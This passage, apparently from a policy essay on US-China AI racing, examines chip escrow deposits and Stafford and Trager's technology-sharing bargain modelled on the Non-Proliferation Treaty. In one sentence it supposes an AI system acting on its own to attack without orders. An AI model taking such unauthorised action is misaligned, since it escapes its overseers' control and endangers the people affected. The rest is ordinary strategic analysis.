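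A large lead could still defeat the escrow, by making the chips seem trivial to A or by letting A recover them by force. To keep the loss significant, Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing something that AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical objects. If A thought it had a 50% chance of recovering the chips, they would have to be worth 180. The host could make recovery harder by destroying the chips as soon as it saw an attack on B, so that A would have to strike B and the host at once.

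Private companies own most of the chips in the United States, so they would bear much of the loss if the president broke a pledge. They would have a strong reason to object, but the president might not feel the penalty much. The escrow discourages a government from choosing to break its pledge, but it does much less to prevent involuntary defection, because losing the chips might not deter an agency that attacked without orders or an AI system acting on its own.

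### Keeping the weaker side in the race

B could also protect itself by staying close enough to A to catch up if A cheated. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a race in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Both sides gain knowledge at uncertain times, and either may cause accidents that harm both. Whichever side first develops an AI that transforms the balance of power benefits greatly, and the other is left worse off.

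Paying the laggard not to race does not work in this model. If the leader paid regularly, it would stop once its lead was too large for the laggard to compete, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid once in advance, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard able to resume the race, and the leader keeps sharing to prevent that. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can survive even when neither side can observe the other perfectly.

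Stafford and Trager's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build the weapons, but only nine have. They acknowledge that American protection of allies also helped, and that critics blame civilian assistance for spreading weapons technology.

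When the rewards for winning the race are high, the bargain can work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is moderate. A laggard that is very close probably has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader that is very far ahead has nothing to fear from the laggard and no reason to share. In the example of the disputed prize, B could safely do without A's promise as long as B's later chance of winning a war stayed above about 0.44. A would have to share enough to keep B above that level, and B would need time to react if A stopped sharing.

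American policy is moving in the opposite direction. Chinese laboratories already learn from American models and are probably months behind rather than years. Learning from those models helps them stay in the race, but Washington gets no promise of restraint in return. The House chairmen want to penalize what they call illicit extraction, and IFP recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. If these measures succeed, Beijing will have more to fear and be less able to resume the race.

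Washington would also have trouble sharing discoveries because American companies own the most valuable ones and would resist giving them to Chinese competitors. Stafford and Trager treat each side as a single actor that decides what to disclose, but a firm could withhold its best method and break the bargain without the president's knowledge. They also expect a leader to find it hard to profit from a discovery while concealing it, because the product would reveal the advance. That is less reassuring if a laboratory uses the discovery internally to build its next model.

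The speed of progress may matter more than the size of the gap. IFP considers a scenario in which automated research produces advances as large as Anthropic's Mythos every week or even every day. A could then stop sharing and gain a decisive lead before B had restarted its own programme.
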